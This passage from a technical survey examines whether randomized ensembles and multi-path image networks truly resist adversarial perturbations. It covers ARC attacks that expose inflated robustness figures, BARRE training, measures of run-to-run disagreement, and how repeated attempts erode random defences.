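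In Meunier's example, $p$ is 0 between −0.5 and 0.5 and 1/2 outside that range. Thresholds below 1/2 give a fixed classifier with a risk of 1, and thresholds of 1/2 or more give the classifier that always outputs −1, which has a risk of 1/2. The mixture's risk is the average of these two, 3/4.

For a mixture, comparing $p(x)$ with a threshold amounts to a weighted vote, which requires running every member, while the random mixture runs only one. The theorem therefore implies that the benefit of randomness in the two-class case is less computation at inference, so a random mixture can still be useful to a defender with a fixed computing budget.

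It also matters whether the voting classifier belongs to the family the defender can choose from. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues show that a mixture has no advantage over its family if the family's decision regions are closed under union and intersection. For any two of its classifiers, such a family also contains one that answers +1 where either does and one that answers +1 where both do. Linear classifiers lack this property. In one example with four data points, every linear classifier has a risk of at least 1/3, but an equal mixture of two has a risk of 1/4. The paths of a multi-path network generally lack this property too, because combining two paths gives a larger network that isn't itself a path. Drawing paths at random could therefore be more robust than every fixed path.

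With three or more classes, a mixture can beat every possible fixed classifier. Take three equally common images, each from a different class, at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length $2\varepsilon$. The attacker can move any image by $\varepsilon$, so two images can end up at the midpoint of the side between them. To protect an image, a fixed classifier must give its label to both of the midpoints next to it. Any two corners share a midpoint, so a fixed classifier can protect only one image and has a risk of at least 2/3. A random classifier that tosses a coin between the two possible labels at each midpoint has a risk of 1/2. This example doesn't work with two classes, because at least two corners would have the same label, and that label would be correct for both at their midpoint.

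In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) systematically study when randomness helps on data made up of separate points. They construct several distributions in which it significantly lowers the best achievable risk, and identify three structural conditions the data must meet for there to be any gain.

The two-class theorem doesn't cover CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. But the triangle example requires that the attacker can turn images of different classes into the same image. This should be rare at 8/255, because a perturbation that small doesn't change what a photograph shows. If it never happens, some fixed classifier could in principle be right on every attacked image, and randomness could not improve on it. Nobody knows how to train that classifier, so whether mixtures of image networks help in practice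 depends on what current training methods can produce with a given amount of computation. Only experiments can show this.

### How much the members have to differ

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also give an exact formula for how much a mixture gains over its own members. For each image, let $v$ be the total probability of the members the attacker can fool one at a time, and $m$ the largest probability the attacker can fool with a single perturbation. They call the difference $\pi = v - m$ the matching penny gap, after a coin game in which a predictable player always loses. Then

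$$R(\text{mixture}) = \sum_i \alpha_i R(f_i) \;-\; \mathbb{E}[\pi]$$

where $R$ is the adversarial risk. In the two-classifier example, $v = 1$ and $m = 1/2$, so the gap is 1/2. The formula holds for any number of members and classes. A mixture beats its best member exactly when the average gap exceeds the difference between the members' average risk and the lowest risk among them. A weak member therefore does harm unless the attacker has to choose between fooling it and fooling the others.

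Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, work this out for two members. Let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be their adversarial risks, and let $q$ be the share of images on which the attacker can fool either member but not both at once. The mixture beats both members if and only if

$$q > |\eta_1 - \eta_2|$$

and the best choice is then to use each half the time, for a risk of $\tfrac12(\eta_1 + \eta_2 - q)$. Otherwise the defender should simply use the better member. No weighting such as 90/10 can be the only best choice. If both members have 50% robust accuracy, raising the mixture to 55% requires $q$ = 10%.

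For $M$ members with risks in increasing order, $0 < \eta_1 \le \dots \le \eta_M$, they prove that

$$\min_{k}\, \frac{\eta_k}{k} \;\le\; \eta(\alpha) \;\le\; \eta_M$$

These results hold for any classifiers and any closed and bounded perturbation set. The upper limit means that a mixture is never less robust than its least robust member. Averaging the members' scores gives no such guarantee, because if one member is confidently wrong on one image and another on a different image, the combined score can be wrong on both.

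The lower limit is the lowest risk that any mixture could achieve if its members had the stated risks. Real mixtures often have a much higher risk, because the limit assumes that the members' weaknesses overlap as little as possible.

A check of this kind would have exposed the problem with boosted adversarial training. In 2022, Dbouk and Shanbhag trained such a mixture of two ResNet-20 networks for CIFAR-10, using the first about 90% of the time. The first network had 45.66% accuracy under PGD, and the second had 0%, since nothing in its training protects it from attacks made on itself. An attacker can fool the first network wherever possible and the second everywhere else. That leaves an expected accuracy of at most 10% on 54.34% of the images and 90% on the other 45.66%, or 46.5% overall. The accuracy measured with averaged PGD was 61.10%, which can't be right because it exceeds this limit.

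### Attacking the members in turn

Dbouk and Shanbhag explain the error with a theorem about mixtures of linear classifiers. At every step, averaged PGD takes the same step as ordinary PGD would against a single linear classifier whose weights are a weighted sum of the members' weights. That classifier may not resemble any member of the mixture. In the two-classifier example, it is initially the classifier that adds the scores, which the attacker can't fool.

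A proof using two classifiers with opposite weights shows that averaged PGD can fail completely. If the scores are $b + w\cdot\delta$ and $b - w\cdot\delta$, the gradients cancel wherever the scores are equal. An attack that starts there never moves, although a step in either direction would fool one of the two classifiers.

Their alternative is called ARC, for Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers. It tracks the number of members fooled, weighted by their probabilities, instead of the average loss. For linear members it works as follows:

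1. Start with no perturbation, and take the members in order of probability, the most likely first.
2. For the current member, compute the distance $\zeta$ to its decision boundary and the direction $g$ that gets there soonest.
3. If $\zeta$ is below the limit $\varepsilon$, add enough of $g$ to the existing perturbation to fool this member, even after rescaling the result to length $\varepsilon$.
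4. Keep the new perturbation if the expected accuracy is no higher than before. Otherwise go back to the previous one.
5. Move on to the next member.

The candidate in step 3 is

$$\hat\delta = \varepsilon\, \frac{\delta + \beta g}{\|\delta + \beta g\|}$$

where the attack computes $\beta$ from $\zeta$ and the current $\delta$. In the two-classifier example, the first member gives (−1, 0), which lowers the expected accuracy to 50%. For the second member $\beta$ is about 4, and the candidate is (−0.24, −0.97). This fools the second member instead of the first, so the result stays at 50%, the correct answer.

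If every member is right on the clean image and some allowed perturbation fools at least one of them, ARC is proved to find a perturbation that fools at least one. It may not find the one that fools the most members. If the limit in the example is raised to 1.2, lowering both scores by about 0.85 becomes enough to fool both members. The averaged-gradient attack lowers both scores equally and fools both, but one pass of ARC still ends at (−0.53, −1.08) and fools only the second. Each attack can miss perturbations the other finds, so a careful tester would run both and keep the lower accuracy for each image.

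For neural networks, ARC replaces each member by a linear approximation around the current image, finds the nearest boundary with another class, and repeats the loop, usually 20 times on CIFAR-10. The guarantee doesn't extend to this version. Dbouk and Shanbhag tested it on mixtures made by boosted adversarial training:

| Dataset and network | One adversarially trained network, PGD | Mixture of two, averaged PGD | Mixture of two, ARC |
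|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.73% | 61.61% | 47.43% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-4 | 51.88% | 63.86% | 48.65% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 22.29% | 33.37% | 17.45% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 24.33% | 35.92% | 19.54% |

The perturbation limit is 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the other datasets. In every row, the mixture appears at least 9 points better than the single network under averaged PGD and at least 3 points worse under ARC.

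The comparison is slightly unfair to the mixture, because ARC is also a little stronger than PGD against a single network. Under ARC, the adversarially trained ResNet-20's accuracy falls to 42.36%, so adding the second network lowers accuracy by 1.65 points, not 5. There is still no reason to add it, and among the weights tested, the ResNet-20 mixture did best under ARC with all the weight on the first network.

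Two further results fit their explanation. Giving averaged PGD a random start raised the measured accuracy from 61.10% to 62.80%, and adding ten restarts raised it to 62.95%. Restarts normally make an attack stronger, but here they only helped it find a higher average loss. When the mixture used the first network at least 80% of the time, attacking that network alone lowered accuracy more than any of the averaged attacks did.

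ARC can also overestimate robustness. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, it left the mixture with 52.01% accuracy but reduced the first member to 49.01% and the second to 0%. By the same arithmetic as before, the mixture's robust accuracy can't exceed 50% with any weights, so the attack on the mixture must have missed some perturbations that the attacks on single members found.

The most useful test for path selection used three ResNet-20 networks trained with DVERGE, the method that gives each network different weaknesses. Each was about 87% accurate on images made to fool another of the three, but almost never right on images made to fool it. A mixture that used each network a third of the time was 14.88% accurate against ARC at 8/255, even though the networks seemed ideal for a mixture. Against averaged PGD at the same strength, it was 43.36% accurate, close to an adversarially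 trained network.

If no perturbation had fooled all three networks at once, at least one would have been right on every image, and the expected accuracy would have been at least 33%. It was 14.88%, so ARC found a single perturbation that fooled all three on at least 55% of the images, even though transfer between pairs was low. Ensemble-in-One trains its paths much as DVERGE trains its networks, so low transfer between its paths would be weak evidence that choosing paths at random is safe.

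### Mixtures that still gain

Some mixtures hold up better, such as one in Dbouk and Shanbhag's 2022 paper that combines eight networks, each given ordinary adversarial training from different random starting weights. Its robust accuracy under the ARC attack rose with the number of networks, but by less than 3 percentage points in total. These tests limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation.

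Their 2023 paper presents a better training method, BARRE. The first member is an ordinary adversarially trained network. Each new member starts as a copy of the previous one and trains on attacks against the whole mixture, including itself. This is the main difference from boosted adversarial training, where the second network was not trained on attacks against itself and had no robustness. During training, BARRE also lowers the probability of choosing the members that the attacks fool most often.

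On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, five ResNet-20 networks trained this way had 47.35% accuracy under ARC, compared with 41.99% for a single network. Clean accuracy rose from 73.18% to 76.28%. Five independently trained networks reached 45.77% under ARC, so about 70% of the gain in robustness came from using several robust networks, and the rest from training them as a mixture.

Dbouk and Shanbhag also compared BARRE with MRBoost, a method that trains several networks to work together and averages their outputs:

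| Networks | ResNet-20, one drawn at random | ResNet-20, all averaged | ResNet-18, one drawn at random | ResNet-18, all averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.99% | 41.99% | 48.7% | 48.7% |
| 2 | 44.38% | 44.68% | 50.51% | 50.72% |
| 3 | 45.41% | 46.09% | 51.57% | 52.15% |
| 4 | 46.44% | 46.34% | 52.13% | 52.15% |

With four networks, random choice is about as robust as averaging and takes a quarter of the computation per query. This is in line with the two-class theorem, though these problems have ten classes and the two columns use differently trained networks. Averaging gives about one to one and a half points more clean accuracy. A single larger network, an adversarially trained ResNet-18, scored 48.72%, more than the five ResNet-20 networks, but it takes about 14 times as much computation to run as one ResNet-20. The mixture could be the better choice for a device with plenty of memory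 and a slow processor.

A random mixture can be more robust than any of its members, even under ARC, an attack designed for mixtures. The gain on CIFAR-10 is about 3 to 5 points, well below the 13 that Pinot and colleagues first reported. The true gain may be smaller still, because ARC gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy and has to fool more members at once as the mixture grows.

### From five members to half a million paths

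The theory sets almost no limit on how robust a mixture of half a million paths could be. If every path had a risk of 50%, the lower bound on the risk of a mixture of 524,288 paths would be about one in a million. For five networks with the risk of the single ResNet-20, the bound would be 11.6%, but the measured risk was 52.65%. According to the table, the second ResNet-20 added 2.4 points and the next two added about one point each. These figures don't support extrapolating to a mixture of thousands.

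The robustness of the mixture depends on how many members one perturbation can fool. Suppose the example has $N$ members with scores $0.1 + d_1, \dots, 0.1 + d_N$, and the limit on total length is still 1. Fooling $k$ members takes a length of just over $0.1\sqrt{k}$, so the attacker can fool 99. With 200 members, the expected accuracy under this attack is about 50%. The averaged-gradient attack lowers every score by only 0.07 and fools no members, so the measured accuracy is 100%. With half a million members, 99 are a negligible share, and the defence really would be close to perfect.

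Real paths can't be as separate as the members in the example, which each depend on their own coordinate. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values, so at most 3,072 paths can have gradients at right angles to one another. More could be nearly at right angles, but there is little reason to expect this of paths built from 38 shared sets of layer weights. The three DVERGE networks shared no weights, but one perturbation could fool all three on most images.

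The example with 200 members also affects how to test a network with many paths. Computing the average gradient exactly, as a tester could for a switching network with 100 paths, removes the sampling noise but not the error that ARC exposed. The attacks on all six of Fu's masks also relied on averages, which Dbouk and Shanbhag expect to be misleading. Running ARC on those masks would be informative and take little compute, since there are only six.

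ARC doesn't scale to half a million paths. At each step, it makes a candidate perturbation for every member and checks each candidate on all members, so the number of forward runs grows with the square of $M$. Six masks need 36 runs per step and 100 paths need 10,000, which is manageable, but a network with 524,288 paths would need about 275 billion for a single image. Gradients are a smaller problem. ARC needs one for each rival class it considers, but on CIFAR-100, checking only the four most likely rivals cut a test from 50 minutes to under four and changed the measured accuracy by at most 0.13 points.

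A tester would have to work with a sample of paths. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that a vote over draws fixed in advance can stand in for a random classifier if the number of draws grows with the logarithm of the number of possible perturbations, regardless of how many versions of the classifier there are. At 8/255, each of the 3,072 values can change in 17 ways, so there are $17^{3072}$ possible perturbations, and the logarithm of that number is about 8,700. By similar reasoning, a standard bound requires about 435,000 sampled paths, which is most of the paths in the network, to guarantee that the sample's accuracy is within ten points of the true figure for every perturbation at once.

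A tester doesn't need such a strong guarantee to find a weakness, though. Running ARC on 100 sampled paths, then scoring the resulting image on several hundred fresh ones, would be enough. Apart from a small sampling error, the score is an upper bound on the robust accuracy, because any perturbation that fools most of the fresh paths will fool most of the network's paths. If accuracy is much higher on the fresh paths than on the 100 that ARC attacked, the perturbation has overfitted to the sample, and the tester should attack more paths before concluding that the defence works.

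## How much accuracy changes from one draw to the next

Expected accuracy is an average over all the paths a network might draw, but each query uses only one. Calling random paths unstable may mean any of three things. The network may be less accurate on average, because training had to make many paths work instead of one. Its test score may vary between runs. Or the same image may get different labels when submitted twice. A network can do well on one of these and badly on another, so each needs its own measure.

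### Three measures

Suppose a test set has $n$ images, and the network labels image $i$ correctly with probability $c_i$ over the random draw of the path. The average accuracy lost is

$$\text{loss} = A_0 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i c_i$$

where $A_0$ is the accuracy of a comparable network with a single path.

The spread is the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the test score over repeated runs. Let $r_i$ be 1 if the network gets image $i$ right in a given run and 0 if not. Then

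$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\Big[\sum_i c_i(1-c_i) + \sum_{i \ne j} \mathrm{Cov}(r_i, r_j)\Big]$$

The covariance of two images is positive if the network tends to get them right in the same runs. It is zero if the software draws a new path for each image. If the software uses one path for the whole test set, the sum of the covariances can be large, because a poor path may fail on many images.

The disagreement rate $D$ is the share of images that get different labels in two independent runs. If image $i$ gets label $k$ with probability $\pi_{ik}$, then

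$$D = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \sum_k \pi_{ik}^2$$

The inner sum is the chance that both runs give image $i$ the same label. The formula has no covariances, so its result doesn't depend on whether errors on different images occur together or separately.

Take 10,000 images. The network always gets 9,000 right, always gives 600 the same wrong label, and gets the other 400 right half the time, with one particular wrong label otherwise. Mean accuracy is 92%. Two runs disagree on half of the 400, which is 2% of all images. The spread depends on how the 400 behave together:

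| How the 400 uncertain images behave | Accuracy in a run | Standard deviation | Average disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| New path for each image | Usually 91.8% to 92.2% | 0.1 points | 2% |
| One path per run, all 400 succeed or fail together | 90% or 94% | 2 points | 2% |
| One path per run, 200 succeed whenever the other 200 fail | Always 92% | 0 | 2% |

The last network changes its answer on as many images as the others do, although its test scores alone would make it look perfectly stable. With a new path for each image, the standard deviation of accuracy would be only 0.5 points even if the network had a 50% chance of classifying each of the 10,000 images correctly.

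When the covariances are zero, the spread does give an estimate of how many answers change. The share of images that switch between right and wrong from one run to the next is

$$s = 2n\sigma^2$$

The disagreement rate is at least this high, since a label can also change from one wrong class to another.

### Accuracy lost by adding options

The clearest evidence on average accuracy comes from an experiment where Dong and colleagues varied the choice of normalisation at each layer. The options came from two families, batch normalisation and normalisation computed from each image. Both can average over groups of channels, and different group sizes give further options. All the networks in the table are ResNet-18s given the same two-path training on CIFAR-10.

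| Group sizes on offer | Does each layer choose separately? | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Share of correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per family (batch and instance normalisation) | Yes | 84.29% | 60.69% | 72% |
| 1 to 4 | Yes | 78.26% | 56.29% | 72% |
| 1 to 16 | Yes | 70.99% | 49.74% | 70% |
| 1 to 64 | Yes | 61.72% | 46.42% | 75% |
| 1 to 64 | No | 73.81% | 52.98% | 72% |

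The fixed network with batch normalisation scored 81.84% on clean images, so accuracy was 2.5 points higher with the smallest set of options and 20 points lower with the largest. The last two rows have the same options, but letting each layer choose separately lowered clean accuracy by 12 points. Much of the loss must therefore come from the number of combinations, since a layer has to work with every form its input can take, and there can be thousands of slightly different ones.

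Adding paths also gave almost no extra protection. The share of correct answers that remained correct under PGD stayed between 70% and 75%, so robust accuracy fell mainly because clean accuracy did.

Some sets of options don't work together at all. The network that mixed four types of normalisation ended at 10.45%, even though the four included the pair that did best. But it was trained with ordinary adversarial training instead of the two-path kind, so the options may not be the only cause.

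Dong and Xu found much the same with random filters. When they used them in one layer, their network scored 83.79% on clean images and 61.27% under PGD. When they used them throughout the first block of layers, the scores fell to 73.76% and 53.80%. In both cases, accuracy under attack was about 73% of clean accuracy.

Large random changes need not lower accuracy if each alternative is a good classifier. *Block Switching* (2020) describes a network with several parallel channels in its lower half, each taken from a separately trained model, and a shared upper half. The paper attributes the network's high clean accuracy to the fact that each channel can work with the upper half without the others. The random switching network of Wang's group has a similar structure, and with two blocks it lost less than half a percentage point of accuracy.

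When Cai and colleagues trained five or eight paths on each batch instead of three, the paths became more robust but less accurate on clean images, because each shared copy of a layer had to suit more paths at once.

### The spread between paths

Cai's group also extracted eight random paths from one trained network and ran the same transfer attacks on each, at a perturbation limit of 0.031. The standard deviation of robust accuracy across the paths was 0.46 percentage points for a ResNet-20 and 0.24 for a VGG-16, an older type of image network. They conclude that it hardly matters which path is drawn.

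That seems right for average robustness, but eight paths is a small sample from half a million. If the paths' scores are roughly normally distributed, the true standard deviation for the ResNet-20 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9 points. Cai and colleagues give no spread for clean accuracy. They tested on 1,000 images by default. With that many images, if about 4% of the attacked images switched between right and wrong from one path to another, and errors on different images were independent, the expected standard deviation would be 0.46 points.

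The assumption of independent errors holds surprisingly well for networks trained separately. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained a small CIFAR-10 network 60,000 times, changing only the random seed, and got an average accuracy of 94.42%. He used each test image's misclassification rate to calculate that independent errors would produce a spread of 0.145 points. The measured spread was 0.149 points. By the formula for $s$, a spread of 0.145 points means that about 4.2% of the images switch between right and wrong from one network to another.

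The networks were therefore almost equally good, but they made different mistakes. The networks that scored in the top quarter on one half of the test images were on average only 0.02 points better than the rest on the other half.

Among networks trained for only four passes through the data, the measured spread in accuracy was 0.56 points, compared with the 0.22 expected if their errors were independent. Jordan proves that the excess variance, after a small correction, is an unbiased estimate of the variance in the networks' accuracy on an unlimited supply of new images. The estimated standard deviation was 0.52 points after four passes, so some of those networks really were better than others, but it was only 0.033 points after 64 passes.

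Dong and colleagues' network has about a million paths, which share layers. It was trained on roughly 78,000 batches, each of which updated the weights along one path. More than 92% of the paths were therefore never trained as a whole, although all their parts were. If this leaves some paths much less accurate than others, test accuracy will vary more from draw to draw than it would if errors were independent. Dong and colleagues plot the highest and lowest accuracy under transfer attack for sets of ten pairs of paths, but they do not report the spread on clean images.

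Clean and robust accuracy may also vary by different amounts. In Jordan's tests on ImageNet, real differences in accuracy between networks had a standard deviation of 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of object. Attacked images are unusual in a different way from sketches, so a small spread in accuracy on clean images doesn't guarantee a small spread on attacked ones, or the reverse.

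Wang and colleagues are among the few to report a deviation for accuracy on clean images. An appendix lists it for each defence on CIFAR-10 but not for the unprotected network, so it presumably measures variation between runs. The last column below gives $s$, calculated with $n$ = 10,000.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Deviation | Images that switch between right and wrong, if errors are independent |
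|---|---|---|---|
| Activation pruning | 79.16% | 0.03 points | 0.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 78.04% | 0.07 points | 1% |
| Dropout, rate 0.3 | 78.65% | 0.17 points | 6% |
| Random switching, 10 channels per block | 78.93% | 0.27 points | 14% |
| Random switching, 20 channels per block | 78.76% | 0.20 points | 8% |
| Random switching, 30 channels per block | 78.69% | 0.23 points | 11% |

Even a deviation of a quarter of a point may mean that about one clean image in ten changes between right and wrong. The true share would be lower if the software used one path for many images and some paths were less accurate than others. Gaussian noise lowered average accuracy more than random switching did, but it probably changed far fewer answers.

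The 2021 preprint of Ensemble-in-One mentions accuracy swings of one or two points when the network draws new gates for each input. Independent draws are unlikely to produce swings that large on the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images, where the standard deviation is at most 0.3 points for a network with about 89% clean accuracy. The swings more likely came from a smaller test set, or from using the same gates for a whole batch of images.

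### The defence efficiency score

The ratio that Wang's group used to rank defences is called the defence efficiency score. With $\Delta d$ for the gain in failed attacks and $\Delta t$ for the loss of clean accuracy, the exact formula is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\Delta d}{\Delta t + 0.002}$$

Both quantities are fractions, so the added constant equals 0.2 percentage points. Wang and colleagues include it because chance variation in training can make a very small loss of accuracy come out negative. They recommend comparing defences over the same range of failed attacks or lost accuracy, and averaging the score over several settings of each defence.

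The idea is reasonable, since a defender can nearly always stop more attacks by giving up more accuracy. But random switching loses so little accuracy that chance variation has a large effect on the score. The table applies the formula to results at a perturbation limit of 8/255, assuming that every attack succeeds against the unprotected network. The last column shows how the score would change if the measured clean accuracy were 0.23 points higher or lower, the deviation listed for the largest switching network.

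| Defence | Failed attacks | Clean accuracy lost | Score | Score with clean accuracy 0.23 points higher or lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random switching, two blocks of 30 channels | 48.9% | 0.48 points | 72 | 109 or 54 |
| Random switching, two blocks of 5 channels | 18.8% | 0.43 points | 30 | 47 or 22 |
| Random switching, three blocks of 5 channels | 34.1% | 4.25 points | 7.7 | 8.1 or 7.3 |
| Adversarial training | 56.6% | 7.11 points | 7.7 | 8.0 or 7.5 |

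For the largest switching network, ordinary variation between runs could raise the score by half or lower it by a quarter. Raising the added constant from 0.002 to 0.01 would lower that network's score from 72 to 33, but would lower the score for adversarial training only from 7.7 to 7.0.

A ratio also doesn't show how much protection a defence gives. The three-block network stops nearly twice as many attacks as the two-block network with five channels, but its score is about a quarter as high. A defender who needs to stop a third of attacks can't use the two-block network, even though its score is higher. The numerator also depends on how well the attack handles randomness. An attack that handles it poorly raises the score of a random defence but doesn't change that of adversarial training.

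The score reflects instability only through the average accuracy lost. Two networks with the same average accuracy get the same score, even if one gives the same answers on every draw and the other changes a tenth of them from one draw to the next.

### One image, two labels

The disagreement rate matters most when the label is used to make a decision about a person. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) points out that a random classifier may treat the same individual differently on different occasions, which most people would consider unfair. Ahmadi and colleagues want critical decisions to be repeatable, so they replaced fresh draws with a vote over draws fixed in advance.

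A deterministic classifier can still be wrong, and it will be wrong about the same inputs every time. *ADS-C* (2026) accepts this in its method for stopping competitors from copying a classifier through its answers. The method deliberately changes some answers and uses a fixed seed so that any given input always gets the same one. A user who gets a wrong label can therefore reproduce the error when reporting it. The paper calls this consistency "arguably preferable to nondeterministic answers" for a commercial service.

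Few papers on random defences report how often answers change between runs. The main results for random normalisation, random projection filters, random switching and Ensemble-in-One don't include this rate. Some papers on other random defences report related measurements, mostly for attacked images. Athalye and colleagues counted an attack on random resizing as successful only if it worked in all ten runs. Sharad and colleagues attacked 100 ImageNet images and tracked the average probability of the attacker's chosen label. After 20 steps, it was 0.6 against the weakest random defence and under 0.05 against the strongest. But an average of 0.6 could mean that the attack always works on 60 of the images, or that it works 60% of the time on all of them. The answers would change between runs only in the second case.

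The most detailed measurements are in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. The researchers classified 100,000 copies of each CIFAR-10 test image, each with different random noise, which gives the probability of a correct answer for that image to within a fraction of a percentage point. All three measures can be calculated from these probabilities, but the randomness here comes from adding noise to a single classifier's inputs, not from choosing between paths.

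Measuring disagreement takes much less work than that. If the software draws a new path for each image, the tester can run the test set twice and count the labels that change. With 10,000 images and a true disagreement rate of 2%, the standard error is about 0.14 percentage points. If the software uses one path for the whole run, the tester should repeat this with several pairs of paths.

### Whether training can remove the instability

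Gao and colleagues showed that training a network until its answers stop changing between draws can remove the protection along with the instability, because the randomness then no longer affects its answers on attacked images either. The defence of Ma, Dong and Xu, which uses random weights, lost much of its measured protection in the same way when training made those weights almost constant.

However, Gao and colleagues suggest that future defences could confine the variation to attacked images, which is possible in principle. In the earlier example of two linear classifiers, no single perturbation could fool both. Both classify the clean image correctly, so drawing one at random never changes its label, but on the attacked image two runs disagree half the time.

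On attacked images, eliminating the disagreement between runs would also eliminate the benefit of the hidden draw. Suppose the attacker's best perturbation for an image leaves a share $c$ of the paths correct. The probability that one of two runs is right and the other wrong is then $2c(1-c)$. If $c$ is 60% for every image, robust accuracy is 60% and 48% of the attacked images switch between runs. The switching stops only when $c$ is 0, which means the attack fools every path, or 1, which means no allowed perturbation fools any path and a fixed path would be just as safe.

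The aim is therefore for paths to agree on clean images and fail differently on attacked ones. Training every path on the same labels helps them agree on clean images, but it may not be enough. Wang's group trained each path to classify well, and about 10% of clean images still seem to have switched between draws. One could penalise disagreement between paths on clean images and check whether accuracy under a strong attack stays the same. Unattacked images that are blurred, badly lit or otherwise unlike the training set may be the larger difficulty, because paths that differ near the clean images may well disagree on these too.

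An operator can also remove the instability after training by fixing the random draw. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* tests this with diffusion purification. The paper concludes that deterministic defences are generally about as robust as random ones, but in this test accuracy under attack was 88% with fresh noise for every run and 67% with the same noise every time. Alternating between two noise patterns gave 83%, and cycling through three gave 88%.

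Three patterns are unlikely to protect as well as an unlimited number. An attacker can average over three patterns exactly by computing three gradients per step, but the PGD attack in this test went through the patterns one after another. The 21-point difference is therefore probably due in part to a weakness in the attack, and some of the robustness that the operator appears to lose by fixing the noise may never have existed.

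## Repeated attempts and the choice of deployment

Most tests of robust accuracy give the attacker one attempt per image. In practice, someone who tries to get a banned picture past an upload filter can send it again when the filter blocks it. Under random-path deployment, each attempt goes through a new path. If the perturbation fools a share $z$ of the paths, at least one of $N$ independent attempts succeeds with probability

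$$1-(1-z)^N$$

If each attempt succeeds with probability $z$ = 20%, the chance of at least one success is 67% after five attempts and 89% after ten. With a fixed path, the same image always gets the same result, so an attacker gains nothing by resending it.

### The nag factor

In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues call this weakness the nag factor, a term from research on children who keep asking until a parent gives in. The attacker needs only the label returned on each attempt, not the model's weights or even a confidence score.

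They argue that a random classifier that labels an image correctly with probability $c$ does so $N$ times in a row with probability $c^N$. If the operator instead makes the random draw once and keeps it, the fixed classifier is right with probability $c$, averaged over that draw, and further attempts change nothing. So for the same set of images, the random classifier is on average no more accurate than the fixed one, and its accuracy falls with each further attempt if any image has a $c$ between 0 and 1.

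One test used randomised smoothing, a defence that adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and returns the most common label. Accuracy fell as the number of attempts rose when each attempt used new noise, but stayed constant when every attempt reused the same noise. The drop occurred even when each vote used 100 copies, the number in the original method. The CIFAR-10 images in this test had no adversarial perturbation, so repetition alone was enough to find errors.

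A multi-path network has the same problem if its paths disagree on clean images. A clean image that 5% of the paths mislabel has a 92% chance of getting a wrong label at least once in 50 attempts.

The argument assumes that both versions face the same images, but a white-box attacker who knows the fixed path would make a perturbation especially for it. Random paths can therefore start with an advantage, which shrinks as the attempts add up. How fast it shrinks depends on how the failures are spread over the images, since

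$$\big(\mathbb{E}[c]\big)^N \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[c^N] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[c]$$

With repeated attempts, accuracy stays at the upper limit if each attacked image fools all the paths or none, and falls to the lower limit if every image fools the same share of paths. The random-normalisation network from Dong's group was 60.69% accurate under PGD, compared with 52.16% for its fixed counterpart. After two attempts per image, the random network's accuracy could be anywhere from 36.8% to 60.69%, so a second attempt might remove its advantage over the fixed one. Testing each attacked image on many paths would show where in that range the accuracy falls.

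Some test designs rule out repeated attempts. Sharad and colleagues define robustness through a game in which the attacker may submit only one altered version of each starting image. They included this rule so that nobody could inflate a success rate by submitting one successful image many times with trivial changes. The rule is sensible for scoring an attack, but it means the game does not measure robustness against an attacker who keeps trying.

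Researchers who study diffusion purification have started to count repeated attempts. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that evaluating each image once underestimates the risk, and *DiffBreak* (2024) finds that the defence collapses when the evaluation counts resubmissions. In *Keep It Real* (2025), an attack on 64 correctly classified images reduced the estimated worst-case accuracy to 14.1%, or nine images, after 100 PGD steps. This measure seems to count an image as lost if it is misclassified at any step. If so, the result reflects both an improving perturbation and 100 new random draws, and some of the images might have been lost without any attack.

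Repetition also helps an attacker who has no copy of the model. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) simulates an attacker who sends each probe several times and discards the probes that get inconsistent answers. This raised the attack rate by 16.7%.

### When another attempt doesn't help

The formula applies when the attacker needs only one wrong answer. Suppose instead that a camera system reads a road sign in ten video frames, draws a new path for each frame and acts on the majority reading. A perturbation that fools 20% of the paths then causes at least six wrong readings only 0.6% of the time, so the randomness that helps the persistent uploader hurts this attacker. However, a perturbation that fools 60% of the paths would cause at least six wrong readings 63% of the time.

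A failed attempt may also lock the account or alert a guard. A white-box attacker facing a fixed path can avoid this by checking offline that the image works and then submitting it once. With random paths, even a perfectly prepared attacker fails with probability $1-z$. If one failure ends the attack, the attacker succeeds only with probability $z$, and hiding the path provides real protection. The limit on attempts has to apply to the person or account, because an attacker can evade a filter that blocks only exact duplicates by changing one pixel value by one step.

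### What the benchmarks require

The RobustBench ranking excludes random classifiers because it requires a "fully deterministic forward pass". Croce and colleagues also exclude classifiers whose gradients are generally zero and those that solve an optimisation problem for each query. They exclude random classifiers partly because averaging gradients isn't always enough to test them, so each one needs an attack designed for it, which is hard to standardise for a public ranking.

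They accept that randomness can improve robustness and that some mathematical guarantees depend on it. They say they will relax the rule if a reliable standard test appears. A defence's absence from the ranking is therefore not evidence that it fails.

AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Robust Model Track)* (2018) similarly required decisions to be deterministic and classifiers to be stateless, with nothing carried over from one image to the next. This rule would also exclude a path that changes at intervals. Attackers could make up to 1,000 queries per image, which would have given them many chances against a random classifier.

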